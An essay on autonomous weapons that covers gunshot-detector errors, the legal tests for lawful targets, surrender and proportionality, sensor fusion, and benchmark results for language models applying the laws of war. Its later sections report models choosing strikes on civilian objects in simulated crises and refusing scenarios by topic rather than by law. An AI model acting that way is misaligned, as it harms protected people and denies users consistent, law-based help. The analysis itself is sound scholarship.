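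With a spacing of one metre and a shot at 30 degrees, the delay is 1 × 0.5 / 343 seconds, or about 1.46 milliseconds. The detector measures the delay and calculates the angle from it.

A small timing error can place the shooter in the wrong house. At 30 degrees, an error of 0.05 milliseconds shifts the bearing by about 1.1 degrees, which puts the estimated position 8 metres from the true one at a distance of 400 metres. The bearing error grows towards the sides because the delay hardly changes with the angle there. At 80 degrees, the same timing error can shift the bearing by nearly 5 degrees.

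The speed of sound is another source of error, since it rises to about 355 metres a second at 40°C. A detector set to 343 metres a second would place the 30-degree shot at 28.9 degrees. Measuring the air temperature corrects this, but wind and layers of warm and cool air also bend the path of the sound.

Two microphones alone cannot distinguish front from back, because a shot at 150 degrees produces the same delay between them as one at 30. Practical detectors therefore use several microphones. A single compact group measures direction well but distance poorly, unless the detector can use a second sound.

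### Muzzle blast, shock wave and echoes

Most rifle shots make two sounds. The muzzle blast, the bang of hot gas leaving the barrel, spreads out from the gun. A bullet that flies faster than sound also trails a cone-shaped shock wave, which people near its path hear as a sharp crack. Many pistol bullets are slower than sound and make no shock wave.

The gap between the crack of a passing bullet and the bang of the muzzle blast gives the distance to the gun. Suppose a bullet averages 800 metres a second and passes close to a detector 400 metres from the gun. The crack arrives after 0.5 seconds and the bang after 1.17 seconds, a gap of 0.67 seconds. The detector calculates the distance from this gap and the speeds of sound and the bullet, but it has to assume the bullet's speed. If the bullet really averaged 700 metres a second, a detector that assumed 800 would put the shooter at about 357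 metres instead of 400.

The shock wave can also mislead because it comes from a point along the bullet's path, not from the gun. When a bullet passes close by at 800 metres a second, the shock wave arrives from a direction about 65 degrees away from the shooter. Software that mistook it for the muzzle blast would give the wrong direction for the shooter.

In a street, walls add echoes. For example, a shooter might be 100 metres north of a detector, with a long wall running north to south 40 metres east of both. The echo travels 128 metres and arrives 82 milliseconds after the direct sound, from a direction 39 degrees east of north. A detector that hears both can discard the echo. If a building blocks the direct sound, the detector hears only the echo and will place the shooter behind the wall, 80 metres from the true position, even if its timing is perfect.

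### What tests and audits of shot detectors found

The National Research Council judged in 2013 that microphones were the best available way to locate a shot. Infrared sensors can detect muzzle flashes but have to search a cluttered scene for them, and a bullet is too small to show up well on radar. Boomerang, an American military system, uses several microphones mounted on a vehicle to give soldiers the shooter's general location. The military developed it because soldiers had trouble telling where shots were coming from over the noise of their own vehicles.

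The council nevertheless rated shot detection for small units as needing more development, and called echoes in towns and mountains a "fundamental, limiting factor". This rating reflects expert judgment rather than a field trial with error rates. Figures from daily use come from the police.

ShotSpotter, which many American cities have bought, uses microphones spread across a neighbourhood and compares when a bang reaches each one. Software and then human reviewers decide whether it was gunfire before the company alerts the police. Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 that the company had confirmed as probable gunshots. The office reported in 2021 that police had recorded evidence of a gun-related crime after 9.1% of them.

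The other 91% were not necessarily false alarms, because somebody can fire into the air, pick up the cartridge and leave before the police arrive. New York City's Comptroller published a more informative breakdown in 2024. Of 940 alerts that police answered in June 2023, they confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), judged 47 unfounded (5%) and could not settle 771 (82%). Gunfire could therefore have caused anywhere from 13% to 95% of these alerts.

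The company has advertised an accuracy of 97%, but that figure counted only the mistakes that police departments reported, and an officer who finds an empty street usually cannot tell whether the system made a mistake. The public audits have the opposite bias, because they count only the shootings that left evidence. Neither measures the false alarm rate, which would require knowing what made each sound.

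A battlefield has more real gunfire than Chicago, so a larger share of alerts should be right, but many people fire at once and the sounds overlap. The audits are still relevant to weapons. In New York, officers went to the scene and in most cases could not establish whether anyone had fired, and a weapon that shot back immediately would not leave time for even that check.

Sound is stronger evidence of a target when few other things make the same noise. During the Cold War, the US Navy deployed CAPTOR, a mine moored in deep water that detected submarines by sound, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it detected a submarine. Very few submarines carry civilians, so the sound of one was much stronger evidence of a military target than a gunshot is in a city, but the Navy still had to keep its own submarines away from the mines.

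### The man with the goats

Suppose an army combines the two sensors. Microphones pick up what sounds like a rifle shot from a hillside, and a thermal camera pointed there shows a person holding something long and hot. Each reading supports the other, so the combined confidence that a person has fired a rifle is very high.

Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* describes a man firing a rifle who looks like a hostile target, when a quick look around might reveal that he is shooting a wolf that is hunting his goats. Sharkey used the example to illustrate a weakness of fast human thinking, in which people build a confident story from the evidence in view and don't ask what is missing. The same mistake can be made with sensor data. Microphones and a camera could correctly detect the shot and the man, but "this person fired a rifle" would still not establish that "this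 person is attacking us". More accurate sensors would only make us surer that he fired.

Article 36 argues in its note on targeting people that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make the person holding it a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location.

The sensors might be able to pick up some of the missing evidence. The wolf and the goats are warm, so a wider thermal image could show them, and software could learn to label them. If the man fired away from the soldiers, their microphones would pick up the muzzle blast but no shock wave, which suggests that he was not aiming at them. A person who noticed the animals and the lack of a shock wave would probably work out what was happening. A weapon would hold fire only if its designers had planned for wolves or had programmed it not to shoot when there was no shock wave. The second rule would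 fail if the wolf stood between the man and the soldiers, because the bullet would fly towards them and their microphones would pick up a shock wave.

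## Why does recognising something not settle whether it may be attacked?

Recognition software identifies what kind of thing is in view, but whether that thing is a lawful target depends mostly on its part in the war at that moment. Knowing the kind nearly settles the matter for a few objects, such as warships and missile batteries, but not for most other objects or for nearly all people.

In a district where an army is fighting an armed group, the software on an armed drone watching a track outside a village might correctly report "adult with rifle". The adult could be a fighter on the way to an ambush, a police officer, a farmer guarding sheep, or a fighter who has just called out an offer to surrender. The report fits all four equally well, but only the fighter heading for the ambush is a lawful target.

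### Objects: nature, location, purpose and use

Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Every other object is civilian. The lawyers Sassòli and Cameron argue that nobody could define civilian objects by what they are, and that defining them by what they are not usefully emphasises how few things are lawful targets.

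| Ground | Why the object contributes to military action | Example | What a sensor can match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | It is military equipment | An air-defence radar | Its pulses or its shape |
| Location | It occupies ground that matters to the fighting | A hill above a supply road | The hill, but not its importance |
| Purpose | The enemy intends to use it | A bridge that enemy troops are about to cross | The bridge, but not the intention |
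| Use | The enemy is using it now | A civilian lorry taking soldiers to the front | The lorry, and the soldiers if they are visible |

A target profile suits the radar best because the radar's military character hardly changes from day to day, so a commander's judgement at launch will probably still hold when the weapon strikes. The ICRC puts tanks, fighter jets and warships in the same category. Even so, a correct match can lead to an unlawful strike. A burnt-out tank may keep its shape long after destroying it has stopped bringing any advantage. Some armies also build ambulances, which the law protects, on the same hull as their armoured personnel carriers.

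Software can easily recognise a bridge, but the bridge looks the same whether an enemy column will cross it tonight or has taken another road. To tell which, the attacker needs evidence of the enemy's plans, such as an intercepted order. A commander who has that evidence can give a weapon the coordinates of that one bridge, and doesn't need a general profile of bridges, which would also match a bridge that leads only to a clinic.

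Whether a lorry may be attacked can change within the hour. Suppose an army borrows a bakery's lorry for two hours every morning to carry soldiers. On the ICRC's reading, the lorry is a military objective only during those two hours. A weapon that recognised this lorry perfectly but struck at a random time of day would hit a civilian object 11 times out of 12. The army's plan to use the lorry again tomorrow might make it a military objective by purpose tonight, though the ICRC thinks that destroying such a vehicle outside its military use is unlikely to bring any advantage. This dispute is about the army's plans, which a picture of the lorry does not show.

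The ICRC wants a treaty that restricts autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, because it considers it difficult, if not impossible, to ensure that the weapons strike only military objectives when used against other objects. That may be too pessimistic for some places. If a commander has good evidence that only enemy troops will use a desert road for the next half hour, "lorry" is an adequate target profile there during that time. The software only has to find lorries, because the commander's evidence is what makes them lawful targets.

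### Why civilians have no signature

The law also defines civilians negatively. In a war between states, a civilian is anyone who does not belong to the armed forces, apart from inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an invader. A baker, a baby and an armed shepherd are all civilians, but they share no pattern that a sensor could detect. Sharkey argued in 2012 that programmers have no adequate definition of a civilian to turn into code, because the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense and the 1977 treaty defines civilians only by what they are not.

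Software could work with a negative definition if every lawful target had a reliable signature. It could look for that signature and leave everyone else alone, as the CAPTOR mine listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. Uniforms come closest to such a signature. Combatants must distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack, and where the nature of the fighting makes that impossible, they must at least carry their weapons openly. But other people can carry rifles too, so a visible rifle does not reliably identify a combatant.

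The larger difficulty is that many lawful targets have no signature either. Members of armed groups often wear no uniform, and civilians sometimes join the fighting for a few hours. Soldiers in full uniform stop being lawful targets when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

### Members of armed groups

The fullest attempt to say who counts as a fighter is Melzer's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, which the ICRC published in 2009 after a series of expert meetings. It treats people as members of an armed group for targeting purposes only if they have a "continuous combat function", meaning that their lasting role is to take a direct part in hostilities. Those who only recruit, train, raise money or make propaganda for the group remain civilians under this definition.

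The army may attack the adult on the track if that person has fought for the group all year, even while they are walking to market, but not if they keep the group's accounts and carry a rifle for protection against robbers. A uniform, a distinctive sign, certain weapons or a record of repeated attacks can be evidence of a combat role, but a single image cannot show that record.

Some governments use a different test for who may be attacked. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the ICRC's guidance with the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*. Under the manual, being formally or functionally part of a hostile armed group is enough to make someone a target, so the armed accountant might be one. People applying the two documents could agree on every fact about the accountant and still disagree about whether the attack is lawful, so better sensors would not resolve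 the dispute.

### Civilians who take part in the fighting

Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. The treaties do not define this phrase. Melzer proposes three tests, and an act has to pass all of them:

- **Harm:** the act is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
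- **Direct causation:** the act causes that harm in one step, or is an integral part of a specific operation that does.
- **Belligerent nexus:** the act is designed to support one party to the conflict by harming another.

A person does not need a rifle to pass these tests, and having one is not enough. An unarmed lookout takes a direct part in an ambush. A villager who shoots at soldiers to stop them looting or murdering causes direct harm, but the shot lacks a belligerent nexus because its purpose is self-defence against unlawful violence. Melzer points out that if such self-defence counted as direct participation, the soldiers' crime would turn their victims into lawful targets, which would be absurd.

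The same activity can also count as taking a direct part in hostilities in one context but not in another. A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part, whereas one who drives it from a factory to a port is not. The lorry is a military objective on both journeys, but on the road to the port an attacker has to count the driver's probable death as civilian harm.

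Participation in hostilities includes preparing for a specific attack, travelling to it and returning from it. A farmer walking home from an ambush with a rifle is therefore still a lawful target. The same farmer carrying that rifle in a field the next morning could look identical in an image, but is normally protected again unless fighting has become a continuous role.

These tests depend on whether a civilian's conduct, in its circumstances, can reasonably be perceived as designed to help one side against the other, not on the civilian's private motives. Melzer reports near-unanimous agreement among the experts that nobody can reliably determine those motives during an operation. Judging conduct is more practical, but the circumstances include who controls the village, whether soldiers have been looting it and what happened an hour earlier.

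### The rule on doubt

When there is doubt, Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house, school or other normally civilian object is not in military use. Melzer applies the same presumption when it is unclear whether a civilian is taking part in hostilities, so attackers must presume that the civilian is protected.

According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025, but the United States had signed without ratifying. The Pentagon originally denied in its manual that customary law contains a presumption that people and objects are protected. In July 2023 it revised the manual to require commanders to presume this protection unless the available information indicates that the people or objects are military objectives.

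The ICRC describes the rule as an assessment of whether there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack" in the particular situation. The rule sets no percentage, and making a weapon hold its fire whenever its confidence falls below 95% would not implement it. The score for "adult with rifle" measures how sure the detector is that it has found an adult with a rifle, but the rule concerns doubt about the person's status. If 300 adults in the district carry rifles and 60 of them are fighters, a detector that never made a mistake about rifles would still pick out a protected person four times out of five.

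People have used profiles in place of legal judgement too. In "signature strikes", American drone crews attacked groups of men with characteristics that analysts associated with terrorism, without knowing who the men were. Article 36 describes critics' objections that these characteristics did not correspond closely enough to the legal categories and that they weakened the protection of civilian men of "military age" in particular. People took part in all of these attacks, so human involvement does not prevent this mistake.

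### Surrender and wounds

Even if the adult on the track is a fighter, attacking them is unlawful when they are hors de combat, for example after clearly offering to surrender. The protection lasts only while the fighter commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. It covers anyone the attacker should have recognised as hors de combat in the circumstances, so failing to notice is not automatically an excuse.

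A fighter's legal status can change in seconds with little change in the sensor image. The ICRC warns that a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender could look, in sensor data, much like one about to raise it and fire. Someone lying still beside a rifle may be unconscious from wounds, asleep or waiting in ambush, and all three can appear as a warm body lying down. The law permits an attack on a fighter who is asleep or waiting in ambush, but not on one who is unconscious.

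The philosopher Sparrow (2015) argues in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that recognising surrender means recognising intentions. People who surrender intend to stop fighting and place themselves under the enemy's control. They also intend to signal this so clearly that an enemy who missed it would be negligent. The signals vary between countries and kinds of unit. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France understand a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States understand it as a request to talk.

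Some signals of surrender are also false. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is a form of perfidy and a war crime. A weapon that spared everyone with raised hands would be easy to exploit, because soldiers could raise their hands until it left and then resume fighting. A drone cannot take prisoners. Sparrow suggests that soldiers who surrendered to one, with no troops nearby to capture them, would be entitled to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time. Armies might then distrust every surrender to a machine.

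Sparrow also doubted that robots could reliably detect when soldiers had dropped their weapons and put their hands up. That doubt is now dated, since software routinely tracks the position of people's limbs in video. The problem of intention remains even when every limb is located exactly. Sparrow claims only that this problem is much harder than recognising a tank, not that machines could never solve it.

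Sparrow describes three possible standards for how reliably a weapon must recognise surrender, and does not choose between them. It might have to do as well as soldiers actually do, as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. Someone who judges the rules of war by their results should accept a weapon that matches real soldiers, since using it in their place would not increase the number of surrendered people killed. Someone who thinks that attackers owe a duty to each person who surrenders should demand at least the standard of reasonable effort. Sparrow writes that people often fail to recognise surrender but gives no figures, and without a human error rate nobody can tell whether a machine meets even the lowest standard.

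Sparrow then considers four ways round the problem:

- **Human permission for every attack.** The weapon would no longer be autonomous. It could not attack where the radio link failed, or where the fighting moved too fast for a person to decide well.
- **Narrower targets or weaker weapons.** The weapon might attack only unmanned machines, units that are firing, or the enemy's weapons, or it might carry only non-lethal ammunition. But troops would learn to stop firing when it came near, a shot that disables a gun can kill its crew, and "non-lethal" ammunition sometimes kills.
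- **Surrender beacons.** Ships, aircraft and tanks could carry a radio that signals surrender. Irregular fighters are unlikely to have one, and soldiers who lost theirs might have no way to surrender.
- **Suitable kinds of warfare.** Submarine crews can surrender by surfacing and coming on deck. Tank crews turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and climb out. Aircraft in flight have no widely agreed way to surrender, so the question hardly arises.

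Sparrow thinks the last option is the most promising, though it would greatly restrict where armed forces could use these weapons. It would rule out the drone above the village, because surrender is hardest to recognise among infantry and irregular fighters in towns and jungle.

A target may also surrender between launch and strike. A heavy torpedo can run for up to 40 minutes. If its target surrendered during the run, Sparrow would call the result a tragedy but not a war crime, because the target was lawful when the crew fired. A weapon that searches for weeks gives far more people time to surrender, and nobody has checked on any of them. Sparrow remains "conflicted" about whether using such a weapon could be ethical. The ICRC says that using large numbers of weapons that target people but cannot recognise surrender may violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

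### What proportionality adds

Suppose the adult is a fighter who has not surrendered, so the target itself is lawful, but a house stands ten metres from the track. The rule of proportionality then requires the attackers to forecast the harm to civilians and weigh it against the military advantage.

Software can help with the forecast. If four people live in the house, each is at home half the time at this hour, and the missile would kill one in four of those at home, the expected toll is 4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or half a death. But an ordinary or thermal camera cannot count people behind a wall, so these figures must come from other sources. The attackers must also consider foreseeable indirect harm, such as the illness that could follow days later if the blast cuts power to the village's water pump.

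Sharkey's "easy" proportionality problem is how to reduce the harm by choosing and aiming the right weapon. The US military already had software for this, known as "bugsplat". In Sharkey's example, such software might mean that a strike near a school kills 50 children instead of 200. The software does not help with the "hard" problem of deciding whether the strike should happen at all.

The military advantage depends on plans that the drone's cameras cannot record. If the fighter is a lookout who could expose a rescue party crossing the valley in ten minutes, stopping the fighter is worth a great deal. If commanders cancelled the rescue an hour ago, stopping the fighter may be worth very little, even though the image and the expected toll are the same.

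Several governments also hold that attackers should judge the advantage from an attack as a whole, not from its separate parts. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that form one concerted attack with defined limits. Its example is a group of loitering munitions that attack radars as part of a larger operation against an enemy's air defences. The value of destroying one radar then depends on the plan for the whole operation. If the strikes are unrelated, the attackers must justify each one separately.

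No treaty specifies how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. Human commanders have no such figure either, so its absence does not prove that machines would decide worse. But designers who put a number into the software would be making the judgement themselves, months or years before attacks whose circumstances they could not know.

### What else an attacker needs to know about the adult with the rifle

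The table shows which of the remaining questions could in principle be answered with a sensor, which require inference from context, and which require a value judgement.

| Question | What sensors could show | What someone must infer from context | What requires a judgement of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the person wearing a uniform or badge? | Clothing and markings | – | – |
| Is the person firing, and in which direction? | The shot and its direction | – | – |
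| Which side is the person on? | Clothing and equipment | Who wears and uses them here | – |
| Does the person have a continuous combat function? | – | Past conduct and role in the group | – |
| Is a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities? | Present actions | What the actions are designed to achieve | – |
| Is the person surrendering? | Gestures and words | What they mean here, and whether they are sincere | – |
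| Is the person incapacitated? | Posture and movement | The reason for lying still | – |
| Whom else would the strike harm? | People in the open | People indoors, and later effects | – |
| What would the strike achieve now? | – | Both sides' plans | How much that is worth |
| Would the civilian harm be excessive? | – | The forecasts of harm and advantage | Whether the advantage justifies the harm |
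| Is there too much doubt to attack? | – | The strength of all the evidence | How much risk of a mistake is acceptable |

These questions are harder in some settings than in others. In a war between two uniformed armies on an empty plain, a clear view of the person's uniform may establish which side they are on and make a combat role very likely, and there may be no civilians nearby. It still matters whether the person is surrendering or wounded. In the village, the person may not be wearing a uniform, and almost every row needs information from outside the image.

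### How people misjudge the same questions

On 12 July 2007 an American helicopter crew in Baghdad fired on a group of men and killed two Reuters employees, among others. The crew had mistaken a photographer's long lens for a rocket launcher. A US Army inquiry found that some of the other men were armed, which may have made the mistake easier to make.

On 29 August 2021, American drone operators and analysts followed a white car in Kabul for about eight hours. They concluded that its driver was preparing a bomb attack, and the military launched a missile that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver worked for an aid organisation, and the supposed explosives were probably water containers.

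Israeli soldiers in Gaza City shot dead three Israeli hostages on 15 December 2023. The men had come out shirtless, and one carried a stick with a white cloth on it. The Israeli army said the shooting broke its rules of engagement.

These cases support Arkin's point that human soldiers are a poor standard, but they do not give a human error rate, because they are not a random sample and they leave out the attacks that soldiers rightly called off. Better recognition might have prevented the mistake in Baghdad, where the crew misidentified an object. It would have helped less in Kabul, where the cameras followed the intended car all day but the analysts misunderstood what the driver was doing. In Gaza, the soldiers fired even though the signs of surrender were visible.

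## Could better software or more sensors make that judgement?

Better software could make some of these judgements. Given a written description of a military situation, the best AI models already apply the laws of war far better than critics expected when this debate began. More sensors help only if they detect a difference between lawful and unlawful targets. Even if a machine judged well, we would still have to ask whether it should decide whom to kill.

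Critics of autonomous weapons often conflate three claims that each need different evidence. The first is that the sensor data lack the information needed to make the judgement. If a lorry full of soldiers and a lorry full of flour produce the same readings, no software can use those readings to tell them apart. Refuting this claim for a particular weapon would require showing that its readings differ reliably between lawful and unlawful targets.

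Another claim is that software lacks the competence to interpret the data. Researchers could test this by giving software and experienced officers the same evidence on many realistic cases, including some in which an enemy tries to mislead them, and counting the mistakes each makes.

The remaining claim is that it is morally wrong for a machine to decide whom to kill, even if it never makes a mistake. A low error rate does not count against this claim, but a good argument that people still make the decision would.

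### What a second sensor adds

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the philosopher Wood (2026) defends autonomous weapons partly by arguing that combining cameras, radar, and heat and sound sensors can greatly reduce mistaken attacks on civilian objects. Fusion helps less when the sensors make the same mistakes.

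Suppose there are 1,000 objects along a road, and 100 of them are lorries. A radar reports "lorry" for 90% of the lorries and 10% of the other objects, which makes 90 correct reports and 90 false ones. A thermal camera has the same error rates. If its mistakes are unrelated to the radar's, both sensors report "lorry" for 81 of the lorries and 9 of the other objects, so when both report "lorry", they are right 90% of the time.

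Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same result. The odds that an object is a lorry start at 1 to 9. A lorry is nine times as likely as anything else to produce each report, so each report multiplies the odds by nine. They rise to 9 to 9 after the radar's report and to 81 to 9, or 90%, after the camera's. A matching report from a third independent sensor of the same quality would raise the probability to almost 99%.

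Now suppose that 72 of the 900 other objects are decoys that look like lorries to both sensors. Each sensor still makes 90 false reports in total, so anyone who tested the sensors separately would notice no difference. But their agreement is now worth much less:

| Evidence | Lorries reported | Other objects reported | Reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar alone | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Both sensors, unrelated mistakes | 81 | 9 | 90% |
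| Both sensors, 72 decoys present | 81 | about 72 | 53% |

Fog can cause shared misses in the same way. Suppose an ordinary camera and a thermal camera each miss 10% of lorries, and the software reports a lorry if either camera finds one. The pair misses only 1% if their misses are unrelated, but if both miss the same lorries because thick fog hides them, the pair misses 10%, the same as one camera alone.

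Neither the radar nor the thermal camera helps establish who is using a lorry. Suppose 20 of the 100 lorries carry soldiers and the rest carry civilian goods. If what a lorry carries doesn't affect its radar echo or its engine's heat, the sensors detect both kinds equally often, so 20% of the lorries they detect carry soldiers. Adding more sensors of this kind would not change that percentage.

More sensors can help if they provide a different kind of evidence. Suppose 20 of 100 lorries carry soldiers, and a drone saw that 12 of those 20 came from a barracks, but only 4 of the other 80 did. A lorry from the barracks would then have a 75% chance of carrying soldiers. Information missing from one sensor's data may therefore be available from another source. Better software can extract more from the data an army has, but it cannot recover a fact if the data contain no evidence of it. Someone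 also has to interpret the evidence correctly. The American analysts in Kabul had eight hours of video and still misunderstood what the driver was doing.

### Is the judgement beyond computers?

In 2012 Sharkey wrote that a robot's sensors might show that something was human, but little else. He suspected that human-level discrimination, with the common sense and battlefield awareness it requires, "may be computationally intractable", meaning that no practical amount of computing could achieve it. He offered no proof, and added that some unforeseen event could change his mind, though nobody should rely on one. People make these judgements in seconds, though sometimes badly, so human-level performance cannot need an impossible amount of computing unless brains do something that computers cannot imitate.

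Sharkey also thought machines might achieve limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. Radar networks that can tell 40 types of vehicle apart in familiar streets and woods arrived about thirteen years later.

Ronald Arkin was more hopeful, because he expected robots to have better sensors than soldiers and to combine information from many sources faster. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each proposed attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them. Sharkey objected that the governor relied entirely on other systems to describe the scene, and nobody had built those systems yet. It also had no method for working out how a law applied in a particular context, or for resolving conflicts between laws in a new situation.

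Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, added that the governor treats ethics as a list of clear rules with a fixed order of priority. To tell murder from lawful killing, a machine would have to apply concepts such as intention, rights and legitimacy. Sparrow thought this would probably require human-level general intelligence.

Language models have weakened these objections, which were strong when programmers would have had to write out every rule and exception. The models learn from text how people use words such as "surrender" and "excessive", so nobody has to fully define "civilian" in code. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a multiple-choice test of military decisions, proposes something close to Arkin's governor, using small models trained only to flag breaches of military doctrine in a larger planning system's output. But a governor still depends on the description it receives. If the camera software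 reports a broom as a rifle, the governor could approve the attack even if it applied the law perfectly.

Several researchers have suggested that a weapon could refer uncertain cases to a person. Sparrow answers that recognising a hard ethical question takes as much skill as resolving it, so we cannot rely on a machine to identify these cases if we cannot trust it to decide them. This is too strong as a general rule, because a junior doctor can often tell that a patient needs a specialist without being able to treat the illness. We would need to test whether software can do the same.

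The legal scholar Elliot Winter took a middle position in 2020, arguing that machines might already observe better than people but that their judgement lagged behind. Wood cites Winter's article to support the view that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform. Winter's distinction between observation and judgement fits the evidence on recognition better than Sharkey's pessimism about sensors, though the gap in judgement has since narrowed.

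Software can also protect people even if it can't make the whole judgement. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) proposes using it to recognise protective emblems, basic signs of surrender and perhaps people who are hors de combat. The paper rates these tasks as "easy to difficult, but not impossible", and gives the example of a standard detector that found the red crosses on a mobile military hospital's tents and lorries. Blocking an attack needs much less judgement than starting one, because a red cross on a tent is normally a good reason to hold fire, while the lack of one doesn't make the tent a lawful target.

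### How well do recent models apply the laws of war?

Shoker and Dorsey (2026) report in *Testing the Limits* that language models have already helped the US military identify and prioritise targets in Iran. The most detailed public test of the models' legal judgement is a written test, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and asked each model for a plan of action. Three experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists for marking the answers.

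Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92% of the points where a scenario tested it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 88.5% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31% and 38.5%, and they often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that they were protected. Small models matter for weapons because a drone without a radio link has to carry its own computer. When the researchers compressed the weakest model to make it smaller and faster, its score fell from 31% to 7.5%.

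Sharkey's paper gave no reason to expect a score like 92% within fourteen years. But that score does not mean the model would be right about 92% of real attacks, because the scenarios state many facts that sensors struggle to establish, such as where the civilians are. The marking was also uncertain. The three AI models that marked the answers were among the nine under test. In a check on 27 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human experts on whether a decision was lawful in 25 cases when it used the checklists and in 21 when it judged freely, so the lawyers who wrote the checklists had done part of the judging. A majority vote among three markers should remove some mistakes, but small differences between the top models may mean little.

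Five of the models could reason before answering, and asking them to do so raised their compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points and the best score to 94.5%. Li and colleagues ran the tests in January and February 2026. Companies have released stronger models since, so these scores probably understate what software can do now.

Incomplete information did far more damage. On a separate scale from 0 to 1 for the military quality of its plans, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with the full reports, 0.74 when the researchers removed 40% of the information, and 0.52 when they removed 60%. It scored 0.48 when they replaced 40% of the information with conflicting reports. People would also do worse with poor reports, and the study gives no human scores for comparison. More worryingly, the models relied on whatever simple facts remained, such as troop numbers, or picked one of two conflicting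 reports and ignored the other. They did not consistently become more cautious or ask for clarification, which supports Sparrow's doubt about machines that are supposed to ask for help when they need it.

Models are better at refusing obviously unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado in which most of the eight models tested refused more than 90% of 322 requests designed to elicit breaches of the laws of war. But refusing to help someone bomb a hospital is much easier than working out whether fighters have taken it over. Refusals can also depend more on the topic than on the law. In the *WARBENCH* tests, the three large commercial models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any of the equally violent scenarios set in the former Soviet Union.

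A model that answers single questions well may behave worse over a long crisis. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had three older models act for countries in 90 simulated crises, each lasting several turns. All three chose some strikes on civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.9 such strikes per simulation and Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47. The average simulated civilian toll of the models' choices rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Better sensors would not have prevented this, because the models were choosing targets from descriptions rather than identifying objects in unclear images.

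Public tests that start from images are scarcer and smaller. In *Synthesizing the Kill Chain*, Barkley, George and Barati Farimani (2026) showed scenes from 55 short video game clips to four small models with no special training for the task. The models rejected between 80% and 100% of the lorries, diggers and light vehicles that a simpler detector had mistaken for tanks. The best model could tell a working armoured vehicle from a wreck in 39 of 40 clips. The worst did so in 19, slightly fewer than the 20 expected from guessing.

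Telling a tank from a wreck matters in law, and Sparrow expected such judgements about condition to be very hard for computers. But the test did not cover who was using a vehicle. When the models chose a target in a later exercise, Barkley and colleagues told them that every objective belonged to the enemy.

None of these tests comes close to the comparison needed to settle the claim about competence. Researchers would need real sensor recordings of people and vehicles whose status investigators had later established. The cases would have to include deception and missing information, and officers would have to judge the same evidence. *ARMOR 2025* leaves out uncertain sensor data and enemy deception, and warns that a high score does not show readiness for autonomous use. Shoker and Dorsey argue that armed forces should test a model together with its data, its users and the pace of operations,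 because it may behave differently when it has to process thousands of targets quickly. They also say that AI companies do not include the laws of war in the tests they use to decide whether a model is safe to sell.

Anthropic, whose model scored highest in the *WARBENCH* tests, has its own doubts about reliability. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that the company allow "any lawful use" of its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the company's ban on using them in fully autonomous weapons. He wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that the department's undersecretary,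 Emil Michael, accused Amodei of wanting to control the US military personally.

The statement gives no test results, but it carries some weight because the company risked losing a valuable customer by making it. Shoker and Dorsey point out, however, that such "red lines" also improve a company's reputation while its tools help to select targets. Amodei's objection is mainly about competence. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" for national defence, and said the company had offered to help make the technology more reliable. Better models could therefore remove much of his objection.

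### Does the law require the weapon to judge?

Like the ICRC, Wood holds that the law's duties fall on commanders, not on their weapons. He therefore argues that critics who expect autonomous weapons to tell soldiers from civilians are demanding something the law doesn't require of any weapon, since a rifle or a bomb can't do this either. Commanders must know a weapon's weaknesses and avoid using it where those would make an attack unlawful.

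In Wood's main example, an enemy command centre in a city has five to ten civilians inside, and the centre is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it would sometimes mistake a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the commander is allowed to use the drone, and that the duty to minimise civilian harm would rule out the bomb.

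One could object that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, while the drone picks them out and shoots them. Wood replies that the drone is not an agent and cannot carry out an attack in the legal sense. Only the commander attacks, and the commander's target is the command centre in both cases.

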